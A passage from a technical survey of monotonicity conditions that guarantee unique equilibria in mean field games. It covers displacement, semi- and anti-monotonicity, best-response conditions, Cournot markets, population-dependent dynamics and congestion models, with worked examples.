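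The existence theorem requires convexity only in the player's own variables, so it covers games for which uniqueness is unproved. One example is a game with the Hamiltonian b(m)|p|²/2, where b(m) describes how easily players can move through the crowd. The cost of velocity v is v²/(2b(m)), so the marginal cost is v/b(m). If b is 1 in a population moving at velocity 3 and 2 in a population moving at velocity 4, the marginal costs are 3 and 2. The expression in the displacement condition is then (3 − 2)(3 − 4) = −1, so the condition fails.

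Some other interactions between the crowd and the cost of effort satisfy displacement monotonicity. Mészáros and Mou construct examples by adding (C/2)(|p|² − |x|²) to a Hamiltonian with bounded derivatives. For large enough C, the added convexity outweighs the effect of the crowd.

### Adding a private cost to the attraction game

The earlier game with terminal cost −M·x has k = 0 and β = −1, so it is not displacement monotone. A modified version adds a private cost kx²/2 with k ≥ 0, keeps the effort cost c₀a², and lets players move at any speed. Each player's marginal cost at time T is then kX(T) − M, where M is the population's final mean.

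The running cost does not depend on position, so P changes only through noise, and its average over all players is (k − 1)M throughout the game. The best velocity is −P/(2c₀). If M₀ is the starting mean, the final mean must therefore satisfy M = M₀ − T(k − 1)M/(2c₀), or

M ( 1 + (T/2c₀)(k − 1) ) = M₀.

For k ≥ 1, the factor in brackets is at least 1, so the game has exactly one equilibrium at every horizon. The terminal cost is displacement monotone for exactly these values of k. For k = 1 the population's mean never moves, and for larger k it moves toward the origin.

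For k < 1, the factor is zero at the horizon T = 2c₀/(1 − k). Every M is then a solution if M₀ = 0, and there is no solution otherwise. A stronger private cost postpones this degenerate horizon. With c₀ = 1, it is 2 for k = 0, 4 for k = ½ and 20 for k = 0.9.

The same game shows how displacement monotonicity helps with long horizons. If the current mean is m and a time τ remains, the average marginal value of position is

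(k − 1)m / ( 1 + (k − 1)τ/(2c₀) ).

For k > 1, the coefficient of m stays positive and shrinks as τ grows. For k < 1, it is negative and tends to −∞ as τ approaches 2c₀/(1 − k). In general, Ψ(t) ≥ 0 means that the value function at time t is again displacement monotone, so it can serve as the terminal cost of an earlier part of the game without weakening the condition. An argument that joins short games needs this property.

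### From weak monotonicity to displacement monotonicity

The condition entered mean field game theory through a problem about common noise, which affects all players at once and makes the population flow random. Ahuja (2014), in *Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, motivates the problem partly with financial markets, where market-wide shocks affect every participant. The usual existence proof applies Schauder's theorem to a compact set of deterministic flows, but Ahuja could not find a suitable compact set of random flows.

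Ahuja instead proved existence on a short interval by contraction, then used a condition called weak monotonicity to extend the solution to any horizon. This condition also gave uniqueness. In Ahuja's model, each player has an effort cost of ½a² and a terminal cost that is convex in the player's own position. Because of this convexity, weak monotonicity is weaker than the Lasry–Lions condition in this model, although neither implies the other for general costs. Weak monotonicity covers linear-quadratic games that violate the Lasry–Lions condition.

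Gangbo and colleagues named displacement monotonicity after displacement convexity in optimal transport. They describe Ahuja's condition as essentially equivalent to it. They studied the master equation, a single equation for the value U(t, x, m) of a player at x when the population is m. If equilibria are unique, U contains the solution of the game from every starting time and distribution.

Their main advance was to extend the condition to nonseparable Hamiltonians. They proved that the solution of the master equation remains displacement monotone at all earlier times, and used this to construct a smooth solution for any horizon. They could prove that Lasry–Lions monotonicity is preserved in the same way only when the Hamiltonian is separable.

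The theorem of Gangbo and colleagues requires individual noise and excludes terminal costs that grow quadratically, such as kx²/2. Mészáros and Mou proved uniqueness without either restriction. Their condition on the Hamiltonian is also weaker, although the two conditions are equivalent in the separable case.

### Semi-monotonicity

One can relax displacement monotonicity by allowing the expectation to be somewhat negative:

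E [ ( ∂ₓG(X₁, m₁) − ∂ₓG(X₂, m₂) )·(X₁ − X₂) ] ≥ −C_G E|X₁ − X₂|².

A cost that satisfies this for some constant C_G ≥ 0 is displacement semi-monotone. Mou and Zhang (2022) point out in *Mean Field Games of Controls* that both main monotonicity conditions imply displacement semi-monotonicity when ∂ₓₓG is bounded. If the cost is Lasry–Lions monotone, the interaction term is non-negative, and the bound on ∂ₓₓG limits how negative the remaining term can be.

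Semi-monotonicity gives an explicit horizon for uniqueness. Suppose the expression in the condition on the running cost is at least C_a E|a₁ − a₂|² − C_x E|X₁ − X₂|². Let S be the integral of E|a₁ − a₂|² over the game. Two equilibria start from the same positions, so E|X₁ − X₂|² is at most t·S at time t. Its value at T is then at most TS, and its integral over the game is at most (T²/2)S. Inserting these bounds into the identity for Ψ gives

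( C_a − T·C_G − (T²/2)C_x ) S ≤ 0.

If the factor in brackets is positive, S must be zero and the equilibria coincide. Jackson and Mészáros (2026) define semi-monotone data by this condition in *Unconditional Well-posedness of the Master Equation for Monotone Mean Field Games*. *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls* (2026) uses the same bound to prove uniqueness for N players whose costs need not be symmetric.

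In the attraction game with a private cost and k < 1, the constants are C_a = 2c₀, C_x = 0 and C_G = 1 − k. The bound is then T < 2c₀/(1 − k), and the equation for M degenerates exactly when T reaches this limit. The bound is also exact in the left-or-right game, where C_a = 1 and C_G = 2 give T < ½. Unlike the general contraction estimates, it has no exponential factor, does not depend on the noise and preserves the sign of the interaction.

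For longer horizons, convexity in one part of the game may compensate for a lack of it elsewhere. Mou and Zhang give conditions on the Hamiltonian under which semi-monotonicity carries over to all earlier times, and deduce that the master equation of a standard game has a solution at every horizon. *On Monotonicity in Mean Field Games Induced by Discount Factor Transformations* (2026) rescales the state and adjoint, using a parameter λ, before pairing them. This adds a positive term proportional to λ² that can outweigh the negative terms from the costs.

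### Anti-monotonicity

Both monotonicity conditions set a lower limit on the interaction term, but uniqueness is also possible when the inequality is reversed. *Mean Field Game Master Equations with Anti-monotonicity Conditions* (Mou and Zhang, 2022) motivates this with the fixed points of a continuous function f on the real line. If f is decreasing, it has exactly one fixed point. If f is increasing, it can have several or none, as f(x) = x + 1 shows. But if the slope of f is at least 1 + ε everywhere for some ε > 0, then f(x) − x strictly increases from −∞ to ∞, so f again has exactly one fixed point.

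Merely reversing the sign therefore isn't enough, because an increasing response must also be steep. On the line, their condition for the terminal cost is

E [ λ₀ ∂ₓₓG η² + λ₁ ∂ₓ∂_μG η η̃ + (∂ₓₓG η)² + λ₂ ( Ẽ[∂ₓ∂_μG η̃] )² − λ₃ η² ] ≤ 0,

where Ẽ averages over the independent copy only, λ₀ and λ₂ are positive, λ₃ is non-negative, and λ₁ can have either sign. If λ₃ = 0, the squared terms are non-negative, so the first two terms must be negative enough to offset them. The term with λ₀ typically makes G concave in x, the opposite of what displacement monotonicity requires.

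In the attraction game with k = 0 and no speed limit, the response has slope T/(2c₀), so there is exactly one equilibrium at every horizon T except 2c₀. The terminal cost −M·x satisfies the displayed inequality with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and λ₃ = 0 at every horizon, including T = 2c₀, so the inequality alone does not ensure uniqueness. Mou and Zhang restrict the constants and also impose conditions on the Hamiltonian.

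A steep response guarantees uniqueness only if it is steep everywhere. A speed limit makes the response flat for expectations far from zero, so the original game can have two more equilibria at long horizons, in which everyone moves at full speed. Even when steepness guarantees a unique equilibrium, players who repeatedly update their expectation to match the outcome move away from that equilibrium unless they start exactly there.

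### When players respond to each other's actions

In a mean field game of controls, a player's costs depend on the joint distribution of the others' positions and actions. For example, the price a trader pays may depend on how much everyone else is buying at that moment. The dependence on actions creates a second fixed-point problem, because at each instant the best actions depend on the distribution of actions they generate.

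Suppose the running cost is c₀a² − κaA, where A is the population's average velocity and κ > 0 makes players want to move with the others. The best velocity satisfies 2c₀a − κA = −P. Averaging over all players gives

(2c₀ − κ)A = −E[P].

For κ = 2c₀ this has either no solution or infinitely many. For κ < 2c₀ it has exactly one, and the running cost satisfies the semi-monotonicity inequality with C_a = 2c₀ − κ and C_x = 0. The Lasry–Lions condition would fail for every positive κ. With the terminal cost kx²/2 − xM and k < 1, the horizon bound becomes T < (2c₀ − κ)/(1 − k), so imitation shortens the horizon for which the bound guarantees uniqueness.

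In 2022, Mou and Zhang showed that all three kinds of monotonicity can carry over to earlier times in these games. They also found that dependence on others' actions can help preserve Lasry–Lions monotonicity when the Hamiltonian is not separable. They left open whether the master equation has a solution.

*The Global Well-posedness for Master Equations of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) completed this programme for the Lasry–Lions and displacement semi-monotone cases, including games with common noise. It proved that the master equation has a solution for every time horizon, assuming that the fixed-point problem for actions has a unique solution and that the resulting Hamiltonian is smooth. The proof also requires this Hamiltonian to depend less strongly on the distribution of other players' adjoints than on a player's own adjoint.

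Jackson and Mészáros removed the assumptions on the action fixed point, hence the word "unconditional" in their title. All their hypotheses concern the running and terminal costs. They show that monotonicity itself makes the distribution of actions unique and, together with smooth costs, makes the resulting Hamiltonian smooth. In the semi-monotone case, they obtain a unique smooth solution of the master equation whenever C_a − T·C_G − (T²/2)C_x is positive. If the costs are displacement monotone or Lasry–Lions monotone, the horizon T can be arbitrarily long.

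Their proof starts from games with N players. They bound the derivatives of the players' value functions, show that one player's influence on another shrinks as N grows, and obtain the master equation's solution as a limit. They then derive the Lasry–Lions case from the semi-monotone one. Bounded second derivatives make the costs semi-monotone, which gives a solution on a short time interval. Lasry–Lions monotonicity keeps the semi-monotonicity constant bounded further back in time, so the solution extends to the whole time horizon.

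These theorems require smooth costs and individual noise, but they allow common noise of constant strength. Jackson and Mészáros note that uniqueness of equilibria under monotonicity follows from standard arguments, and the difficult part is proving that the master equation has a smooth solution.

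## Conditions on how the population's response behaves

The Lasry–Lions and displacement conditions are inequalities on the costs, so one can check them before solving any player's control problem. Graber and Mészáros instead place the monotonicity condition on the best-response map, which is obtained by solving the players' control problems.

Many games depend on the population only through a summary s, such as its mean, a price or total output. If all players expect the value s and choose their best strategies in response, their behaviour produces a summary R(s). An equilibrium must satisfy R(s) = s. One can therefore look for a fixed point among numbers, or paths of numbers if s changes over time, instead of among population flows.

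### Two conditions on the response

The first of their conditions, here called the summary condition, requires that for any two expected values s₁ and s₂,

( R(s₁) − R(s₂) )·( s₁ − s₂ ) ≤ |s₁ − s₂|².

If s varies over time, both sides are integrated from 0 to T. If players have several best strategies, R(s) is a set, and the inequality must hold for every choice from it.

The other condition, here called the position condition, needs no summary. Fix each player's random starting position X₀. Let X be the final position that the population expects her to reach, and let Y be the one she chooses when the final distribution is that of X. For any two such expectations, the condition is

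E[ (Y₁ − Y₂)·(X₁ − X₂) ] ≤ E|X₁ − X₂|².

This form applies when only the terminal cost depends on the population. Otherwise X and Y are whole paths. Both conditions must hold for every starting distribution and every horizon.

The strict versions, where equality holds only if the two expectations coincide, allow at most one fixed point. If s₁ and s₂ are fixed points, then R(s₁) = s₁ and R(s₂) = s₂, so the two sides of the summary condition are equal and therefore s₁ = s₂. The same argument works for X.

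When s is a single number, dividing by (s₁ − s₂)² shows that the strict summary condition requires the slope of R to be below 1. A contraction needs a slope between −1 and 1, so the summary condition also allows responses that fall steeply. There is also at most one fixed point if the slope is above 1 everywhere.

A game in a companion paper, *On Some Mean Field Games and Master Equations* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022), illustrates the difference. People choose how far to shift their position, for example in an ideological space. Shifting from x to y costs (y − x)²/(2T), and finishing at y costs another sy, where s depends on the final distribution. A person who starts at x and expects s finishes at x − Ts.

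If s is the average of x³ over final positions, then R(s) is the average of (x − Ts)³ over starting positions. This average falls as s rises, so there is one equilibrium at every horizon. If everyone starts at 1 and T = 1, then R(s) = (1 − s)³ and the equilibrium is s ≈ 0.32. The slope of R there is about −1.4, so R is not a contraction, and repeatedly replacing people's expectation with the outcome leads away from the equilibrium.

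In the earlier game with terminal cost −M·x, the response rises, so the summary condition stops at the same horizon as contraction.

### From a unique summary to a unique flow

A unique s does not always give a unique population flow. In the left-or-right game, where s is the final average of φ, the response never rises, so it has only one fixed point. But any split of the players between left and right produces that value of s. The strict position condition rules out such cases because "everyone at 1" and "everyone at −1" are different values of X.

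Graber and Mészáros add a smoothness assumption to the summary condition. For every possible s, the value function must be a classical solution of the backward equation, and its optimal velocity must generate exactly one path from each starting point. The summary then determines every player's path, and hence the flow. As with the Lasry–Lions condition, suitably convex costs or individual noise can provide this smoothness.

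The method covers some games whose Hamiltonian is not separable. In one example, the Hamiltonian is s(t)|p|²/2 and the terminal cost is x²/2. The summary s(t) is the population average of a positive function ψ(t, x), and a larger s(t) makes movement cheaper. Write A(t) for the integral of s from 0 to t. A player who starts at x is then at

x( 1 − A(t)/(1 + A(T)) )

at time t, so one can compute the response explicitly. Graber and Mészáros note that this Hamiltonian is not displacement monotone. If b(t) bounds the slope of ψ(t, x) in x, the summary condition holds whenever

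2 E|X₀| · √T · ( ∫₀ᵀ b(t)² dt )^½ ≤ 1.

For constant b, this means 2E|X₀|bT ≤ 1. With E|X₀| = 1 and b = 0.1, the horizon can be at most 5. Longer games qualify only if the population's influence is weaker or limited to a short part of the game. The proof bounds the size of the change in R as well as its direction, so R is a contraction when the inequality is strict. The example therefore does not use the allowance for steeply falling responses.

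### How the four conditions compare

Graber and Mészáros conclude that none of the four conditions implies any other. The table gives examples with effort cost ½|v|². In the table, "yes" means the condition holds for every horizon and starting distribution.

| Terminal cost | Lasry–Lions | Displacement | Summary | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x times the average of x³ | no | no | yes | no |
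| e^(−x) times (2 + the average of sin x) | no | no | yes | yes |
| x²/(2√S), where S is half the average of x² | no | yes | no | no |
| ½x₂² − x₁M₂ + x₂M₁, in the plane | yes | yes | no | no |

The first cost is from the ideological game. For the two populations used earlier to show that x³M(m) violates the Lasry–Lions condition, the integral is again −0.44.

The third example shows that a response can be steeper than 1 in places and still cross the diagonal only once. Players want to be near the origin, but less strongly when the population is spread out. If the average of x² is initially 32 and T = 1, the response is R(S) = 16S/(√S + 1)² for S ≥ 1 and continues smoothly below that. Its slope is 2 at S = 1, which violates the summary condition, but the only equilibrium is S = 9, where the slope is ¼.

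The game in the plane replaces a flawed example of theirs, which was meant to show that the Lasry–Lions condition implies neither of the new conditions. Their example uses a cost proportional to x³ times the average of x³. When that average is positive, a player can lower her total cost without limit by going far enough to the left, so she has no best response.

Players move in the plane, and M₁ and M₂ are the averages of their final coordinates. The terms containing M₁ and M₂ cancel in both the Lasry–Lions integral and the displacement condition, so the cost satisfies both conditions. If T = 3 and both expected averages rise by 1, the resulting averages change by 3 and −0.75. The summary condition then fails because its left-hand side, 2.25, exceeds its right-hand side, 2. The position condition fails in the same way when every player's expected position moves by one unit in each coordinate.

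Graber and Mészáros find a cost that satisfies the position condition without satisfying the summary condition, but only for starting distributions whose mean square stays below a common bound. They say the general case is unclear.

### Markets with an aggregate quantity

Economic models often have a natural summary of the population's behavior. In Cournot competition, producers choose quantities and the price depends on total output. Suppose a producer with reserves x sells at rate q and receives the price P(q + εQ), where Q(t) is the average rate of sale and ε > 0 measures the strength of competition. At time T she pays a convex terminal cost g(x), which can be negative if leftover reserves are valuable. This is a mean field game of controls because each producer's revenue depends on the others' actions.

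Graber and Matter (2024), in *New Uniqueness Results for a Mean Field Game of Controls*, study the gap Q − R(Q) between the output path Q that producers assume and the path R(Q) that results. An equilibrium is a path with zero gap. They prove that the gap is strictly monotone, which is another form of the strict summary condition.

When the running cost does not depend on reserves, a producer keeps her marginal revenue equal to the marginal value of leftover reserves throughout the game, because a unit sold today is a unit less at time T. Let r be the change in her sales when Q rises by one unit and this marginal value stays fixed. In equilibrium, Q solves the same equation at every moment. If r < 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q must be constant over time.

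It remains to compare constant values of Q. When a producer changes her sales, she also changes her leftover reserves, and the convexity of g dampens the change. The slope of R is therefore an average over producers of

r / (1 + Tκ),

where κ ≥ 0 is the second derivative of g multiplied by the sensitivity of sales to the marginal value of reserves. Since r < 1, each of these terms is below 1 and the gap increases with Q.

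One of Graber and Matter's examples is the demand curve P(z) = P₀ − 2√z. When others sell more, a producer's marginal revenue falls and she sells less, so r lies between −ε/2 and 0. They state the result for ε < 2, but the gap is monotone for every ε > 0 because r is negative. The bound ε < 2 keeps the slope of R above −1, which is necessary only for a contraction argument.

This market violates the Lasry–Lions condition. One example, for ε = 1, compares a population in which everyone sells at rate 1 with one in which half sell nothing and half sell at rate 2.1. Average output is slightly higher in the second, but the Lasry–Lions integral is about −0.005. A rise in total output costs large producers more than small ones, but the loss grows less than proportionally with their sales because the price is less sensitive at high quantities. Graber and Matter show that displacement monotonicity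 also fails.

With linear demand, the loss is proportional to sales, and the integral is a positive multiple of the squared difference in average output. *Some Remarks on the Asymptotic Behavior of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Graber, Matter and Rosengartner, 2026) uses this case as its basic example of a game that satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition.

If the running cost depends on reserves, Graber and Matter require it to be convex in reserves and velocity together, with second derivatives of at least c, where c > √2·M and M bounds the effect of Q on marginal costs. They show that R then changes by at most √2·M/c times the change in Q, so R is a contraction at every horizon. For the cost x² + v² + xQ, where v is velocity, c = 2 and M = 1, so the factor is about 0.71. This cost violates the Lasry–Lions condition but is displacement monotone. A Cournot model with a convex cost of holding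 reserves violates both conditions, but the theorem covers it if ε is small enough.

These results leave out noise and the constraint that reserves cannot be negative. Earlier work on Cournot games included such features but had to assume weak competition to prove uniqueness, and Graber and Matter expect uniqueness to hold without this restriction. Uniqueness is easier to prove at a single moment than in the dynamic game, where the value of reserves also depends on expected future output. For a single moment, *Nonlocal Bertrand and Cournot Mean Field Games with General Nonlinear Demand Schedule* (2020) obtains a unique total output when marginal revenue falls with both a firm's own output and total output.

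Light and Weintraub (2019), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, use a falling response in stationary games in discrete time. For example, a firm's state could be its capacity, and s the average capacity. They assume that a firm is more likely to reach high states if its own state is high, and less likely if s is high. They also assume that for each s there is exactly one optimal strategy and one long-run distribution of states, which firms approach from any starting state.

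Suppose two equilibria have summaries s₁ ≤ s₂. Firms that expect s₂ are less likely to move up than firms that expect s₁, so their long-run distribution is lower and its summary, s₂, is at most s₁. Hence s₁ = s₂. Firms then use the same strategy in both equilibria, and the long-run distributions are also the same.

### What it takes to check the response

The older conditions involve only the cost functions, whereas a condition on R requires knowing how the outcome of a solved control problem behaves for every expectation, horizon and starting distribution. Graber and Mészáros acknowledge in the companion paper that their condition involves the costs only implicitly. Given a formula for R in one dimension, one can count its fixed points directly and may find just one even if the condition fails, as in the third example in the table.

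The condition is more useful when the direction of the response is clear without a formula. Light and Weintraub also place their assumptions on optimal strategies, but they verify these assumptions from the costs and profits in models of capacity, product quality and advertising. In the capacity model, extra capacity is worth less when competitors have more of it, so firms invest less. The Lasry–Lions condition does not hold in their applications.

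Knowing the direction of the response is often not enough when s varies over time, because behaviour at one moment depends on expectations about all other moments. Both the non-separable example and the Cournot theorem with reserve-dependent costs rely instead on a bound on the size of the whole response, so the argument is again one of contraction.

Later work has made little use of the new conditions. Jackson and Mészáros's 2026 survey of results on the master equation lists one theory based on these conditions, from the companion paper, and describes its setting as a "toy" deterministic model.

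## When the population changes the players' dynamics

In most of the games so far, the other players affect a player's objective but not how her state changes under a given strategy. In many applications, they affect how her state changes as well. With congestion, a pedestrian who makes the same effort covers less ground in a dense crowd. With network effects, a person's opinion may drift toward the average opinion around her. With contagion, someone who goes out as often as before is more likely to fall ill when more people are infected.

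Achdou and Laurière (2020), in *Mean Field Games and Applications*, write down a general model of this kind. The player's velocity is v(x, m, a), where a is her action, and the Hamiltonian is

H(x, m, p) = maxₐ ( −p·v(x, m, a) − L(x, m, a) ).

If v = a and L is the sum of an effort cost and a crowd cost, H is separable. Otherwise the population usually appears in the same product as p, so H is not separable. Achdou and Laurière note that a game with a non-separable Hamiltonian is never a potential game, so one can't find its equilibria by minimising a potential. Many uniqueness theorems exclude non-separable Hamiltonians. For example, *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games* (2018) proves uniqueness only for jump rates that do not depend on the population.

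A game whose dynamics depend on the population can have several equilibria even if its costs do not depend on the population. Suppose a player's opinion x changes at the rate a + κM(t), where a is her choice, M(t) is the average opinion and κ ≥ 0. There is no noise, the choice a costs ½a² per unit of time, and the terminal cost is −|x|, so players prefer to end with strong opinions. The Hamiltonian is ½p² − κMp. Since neither cost depends on the population, the costs trivially satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition.

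Over the whole game, the average opinion shifts everyone by S = κ∫₀ᵀ M dt. A player who starts at x does best with a = 1 if x + S > 0 and with a = −1 if x + S < 0. If M starts at 0 and everyone chooses a = 1, then S = (e^(κT) − 1)/κ − T, which is about 0.72 for κ = T = 1. So if all players start between −0.7 and 0.7, there is an equilibrium in which everyone moves right and another in which everyone moves left. If the starting distribution is also symmetric and has a density, there is a third in which each player moves away from the origin. For κ = 0, only the third exists.

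### The term that does not cancel

The finite-state model of Cecchin and colleagues shows where the Lasry–Lions proof breaks. With the population term included, a player in state x jumps to state y at the rate a_y + b(x, m), of which she controls only a_y. Write Δu for u(t,y) − u(t,x), the change in her remaining cost when she jumps from x to y. Her Hamiltonian is

H = Σ_{y≠x} ( ½([Δu]₋)² − b(x, m)Δu ).

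The best choice of a_y is still [Δu]₋, but the last term multiplies a function of the population by a difference in the value function.

Take two equilibria (u₁, m₁) and (u₂, m₂) with the same initial distribution, and let Φ(t) = Σₓ (u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂), as in the original proof. When one differentiates Φ, the terms without b give −A − B as before. A is the Lasry–Lions sum for the running cost f, and B is the effort term, which here satisfies

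B ≥ ½ Σₓ Σ_{y≠x} ( m₁(x) + m₂(x) )( [Δu₁]₋ − [Δu₂]₋ )².

Both equations also contribute terms with b. For each pair of states x and y, the backward equation contributes

−( b(x, m₁)Δu₁ − b(x, m₂)Δu₂ )( m₁(x) − m₂(x) ),

and the forward equation contributes

( Δu₁ − Δu₂ )( b(x, m₁)m₁(x) − b(x, m₂)m₂(x) ).

Multiplying out gives eight products. Four of them cancel, and the other four combine into

C = Σₓ Σ_{y≠x} [ b(x, m₁) − b(x, m₂) ] [ Δu₁·m₂(x) − Δu₂·m₁(x) ].

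So Φ′ = −A − B + C. If b does not depend on the population, C is zero and the old proof applies. Otherwise, integrating over the game gives

Φ(T) + ∫₀ᵀ A dt + ∫₀ᵀ B dt = ∫₀ᵀ C dt.

The left-hand side is still non-negative under the Lasry–Lions condition, but its terms no longer have to be zero, because C can be positive.

The two products in C are the extra costs to players who visit the other equilibrium. A visitor who behaves as in population 2 but lives among population 1 makes involuntary jumps at the rate b(x, m₁) instead of b(x, m₂). Each extra jump changes her remaining cost by Δu₁, and the first product is the resulting extra cost. The second product is the corresponding cost for visitors in the opposite direction. When these costs are positive, players have an additional reason to keep to their own equilibrium's behaviour, so two equilibria can coexist more easily.

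The sign of C is not fixed because the change in b can have either sign and a jump can be good or bad for the player. Suppose there are two states and b(1, m) = 0.2·m(2)², while b is zero in state 2. Let state 2 hold 60% of the players in population 1 and 40% in population 2. Then b(1, m₁) − b(1, m₂) = 0.04 and

C = 0.04( 0.6Δu₁ − 0.4Δu₂ ).

C is 0.008 if a jump to state 2 makes a player worse off by 1 in both equilibria, and −0.008 if it makes her better off by 1 in both. C can also be negative when the jump is harmful in both equilibria. For example, C is −0.008 when Δu₁ = 1 and Δu₂ = 2.

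### Stronger monotonicity can absorb the leftover term

Cecchin and colleagues make the terms A and B large enough to outweigh C. Let N = Σₓ |m₁(x) − m₂(x)| be the distance between the two distributions, d the number of states, and D the largest absolute value of Δu during the game. They prove that the equilibrium is unique under four assumptions.

- (A1) The running cost is monotone with a margin: its Lasry–Lions sum is at least C_f·N² for some constant C_f.
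- (A2) The terminal cost satisfies the ordinary Lasry–Lions condition.
- (A3) The rate b is never negative, and it changes by at most L_b·N times a factor that depends on the states other than x. To get this factor, multiply together the shares of players in all those states, once for each population, and add the two products.
- (A4) The margin is large enough: C_f > d(d − 1)( 9L_b² + 2D·L_b ).

The third assumption, the least familiar, requires b(x, m) to become insensitive to the population when any state other than x is nearly empty. Their example is the square of the product of the shares in all other states. With two states, x and y, b(x, m) = 0.2·m(y)² satisfies the assumption with L_b = 0.1. A rate proportional to m(y) does not satisfy it for any L_b, because its sensitivity does not decrease as y empties.

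To see how the proof uses these assumptions, split the second bracket in C into two parts:

|Δu₁·m₂(x) − Δu₂·m₁(x)| ≤ |Δu₁|·|m₁(x) − m₂(x)| + m₁(x)·|Δu₁ − Δu₂|.

The first part contributes at most 2(d − 1)D·L_b·N² to C. It is proportional to N², so the margin in (A1) can absorb it directly.

The second part involves the difference between the two value functions, which only B can control. But B contains only the negative parts of Δu, because players choose to jump only to better states. If Δu is positive for a jump from x to y, it is negative for the reverse jump, so B does contain the missing difference, but with the weight m(y) instead of m(x). The product in (A3) includes the share of players in y and supplies this weight. Writing z for |[Δu₁]₋ − [Δu₂]₋|, the second part is then at most

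L_b·N Σₓ Σ_{y≠x} ( 3m₁(x) + m₂(x) ) z.

Completing the square shows that −½z² + 3L_b·N·z is at most (9/2)L_b²·N². B therefore offsets all the terms that depend on z, leaving another multiple of N² for the margin in (A1) to cover. If the margin exceeds the total of these multiples, then Φ′ ≤ 0 and, as in the separable case, N must be zero throughout, so the two equilibria coincide.

For two states, L_b = 0.1 and D = 1, condition (A4) becomes

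C_f > 2( 0.09 + 0.2 ) = 0.58.

The proof uses only the weaker condition C_f > (d − 1)( 9d·L_b² + 2D·L_b ), or C_f > 0.38 in the example. Keeping the weights m₁(x) and m₂(x) when completing the square lowers the bound further, because each set of weights sums to one. The condition is then C_f > (d − 1)( 5L_b² + 2D·L_b ), or C_f > 0.25. Most of the 0.25 comes from the term 2D·L_b, so the size of D matters more than the other constants.

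For the crowd cost f(x, m) = c·m(x) with two states, C_f is c/2, so a margin above 0.58 means c > 1.16. However, D is part of the solution and also depends on c, so applying the theorem requires a bound on D in terms of the costs.

### Value differences and the time horizon

The first bound of Cecchin and colleagues comes from comparing the value function with the cost of choosing a = 0 throughout. It gives

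D ≤ 2( T·max|f| + max|g| ),

which grows with the horizon. In the example with f(x, m) = c·m(x), L_b = 0.1 and no terminal cost, it gives D ≤ 2Tc. Condition (A4) then requires c/2 > 0.18 + 0.8Tc, which is impossible for T ≥ 0.625, however large c is. With this bound, the theorem would cover only short games, as Cecchin and colleagues point out.

Their second bound does not depend on T, but it assumes that b is always at least some κ > 0. Let L_f and L_g be the largest differences in running and terminal cost between two states. The bound is

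D ≤ max( L_f/(κd), L_g ).

The argument uses two players who start in different states. Part of their random jumping doesn't depend on their current state, so we can make both jump to the same state at the same time, at a total rate of κd. After that they stay together and incur the same costs. The expected time until they meet is at most 1/(κd), and until then their running costs differ by at most L_f.

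The printed proof has a gap. Both players follow the same strategy, but while they are in different states it can prescribe different jump rates, and the proof omits the resulting difference in effort costs. The bound itself is correct, and one can derive it from the backward equation. Let D(t) be the difference in value between the worst and the best state at time t. Going backward in time, D(t) grows at a rate of at most

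L_f − κd·D(t) − ½D(t)².

The first term is the largest possible difference in running costs. The second reflects the random jumps, which mix the states. The third is what a player in the worst state can save by choosing to jump to the best one. The whole expression is negative when D(t) exceeds L_f/(κd), which proves the bound.

The third term also gives a bound when κ = 0. The expression is then negative for D(t) > √(2L_f), so

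D ≤ max( √(2L_f), L_g )

at every horizon, with no lower limit on b. A bad state can't be much worse than a good one for long, because the player can pay to leave it.

In the example, L_f = c and D is at most √(2c). Condition (A4) becomes c/2 > 0.18 + 0.4√(2c), which holds for c above about 1.93. The equilibrium is then unique for every horizon and every initial distribution. Sufficiently strong aversion to crowds always satisfies the condition here because the margin C_f grows in proportion to c, while the bound on D grows only in proportion to √c.

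### Lions's condition for congestion

An older condition for players who move in continuous space comes from Pierre-Louis Lions's lectures at the Collège de France. Achdou and Porretta (2017), in *Mean field games with congestion*, state it for costs that depend on the density m(x) at the player's own position. The crowd costs F and G must increase with the density. The Hamiltonian H(x, m, p), which here excludes F, must make the following matrix positive semidefinite for all x, m > 0 and p:

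| | Density | Slope p |
|---|---|---|
| **Density** | −(2/m) ∂ₘH | ∂ₘ∇ₚH (as a row) |
| **Slope p** | ∂ₘ∇ₚH (as a column) | 2D²ₚₚH |

The matrix comes from the sign condition given earlier for Hamiltonians that depend on the crowd. One joins the two solutions by a straight line and asks that the expression in that condition increase along it. If the density changes by z and the slope by r, the rate of increase is

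Q = −∂ₘH·z² + m·z( ∂ₘ∇ₚH·r ) + m·r·D²ₚₚH r,

which is m/2 times the quadratic form of the matrix. When Q is never negative, the two-solution argument works for every horizon.

The condition therefore requires H to be convex in p, as usual, and to fall or stay constant as the density rises, so that crowding never makes movement cheaper. It also limits the mixed term, which describes how crowding changes a player's velocity. On the line, this limit is

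m( ∂ₘ∂ₚH )² ≤ 4( −∂ₘH )( ∂ₚₚH ).

If H does not depend on m, only convexity remains, and the condition reduces to the ordinary Lasry–Lions argument.

In the standard congestion model, the cost of moving at velocity a is ½(m + k)^α·|a|², with α > 0 and k > 0. The Hamiltonian is |p|²/( 2(m + k)^α ), and the best velocity is −p/(m + k)^α, so players slow down in dense places. The constant k keeps the cost of movement positive where nobody is present. At m = p = 1, and with k close to zero, Q is approximately

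½α·z² − α·z·r + r².

Its smallest value for a given z is ¼α(2 − α)z², at r = ½αz. It is non-negative exactly when α ≤ 2. For Hamiltonians proportional to |p|^β/(m + k)^α, Achdou and Porretta give the general limit

α ≤ 4(β − 1)/β,

which is 2 for β = 2 and about 1.33 for β = 1.5.

They prove that for 1 < β ≤ 2 and α within this limit, a solution exists for every horizon, and that it is unique under a strict version of the condition. They work with weak solutions because in general one can't show that the density stays bounded or positive, and smooth solutions are hard to construct without such bounds. Earlier results obtained smooth solutions by restricting the growth of the costs and assuming a short horizon.

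Achdou and Laurière use a model of this type with β = 2 and α = ¾ to simulate 3,300 people leaving a 50-by-50-metre hall through two exits. At the starting density of 4 people per square metre, a pedestrian moves at about 30% of the speed that the same slope of the value function would produce in an empty hall. Despite this substantial slowdown, α is well below the limit of 2.

In *On the system of partial differential equations arising in mean field type control*, Achdou and Laurière (2015) carry out the two-solution calculation for a planner who chooses one strategy for everybody. The mixed term cancels in the planner's problem, but m·H must be concave in m. For the congestion model this requires α ≤ 1, so for some values of α the game's condition holds but the planner's condition does not.

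### When Lions's condition fails

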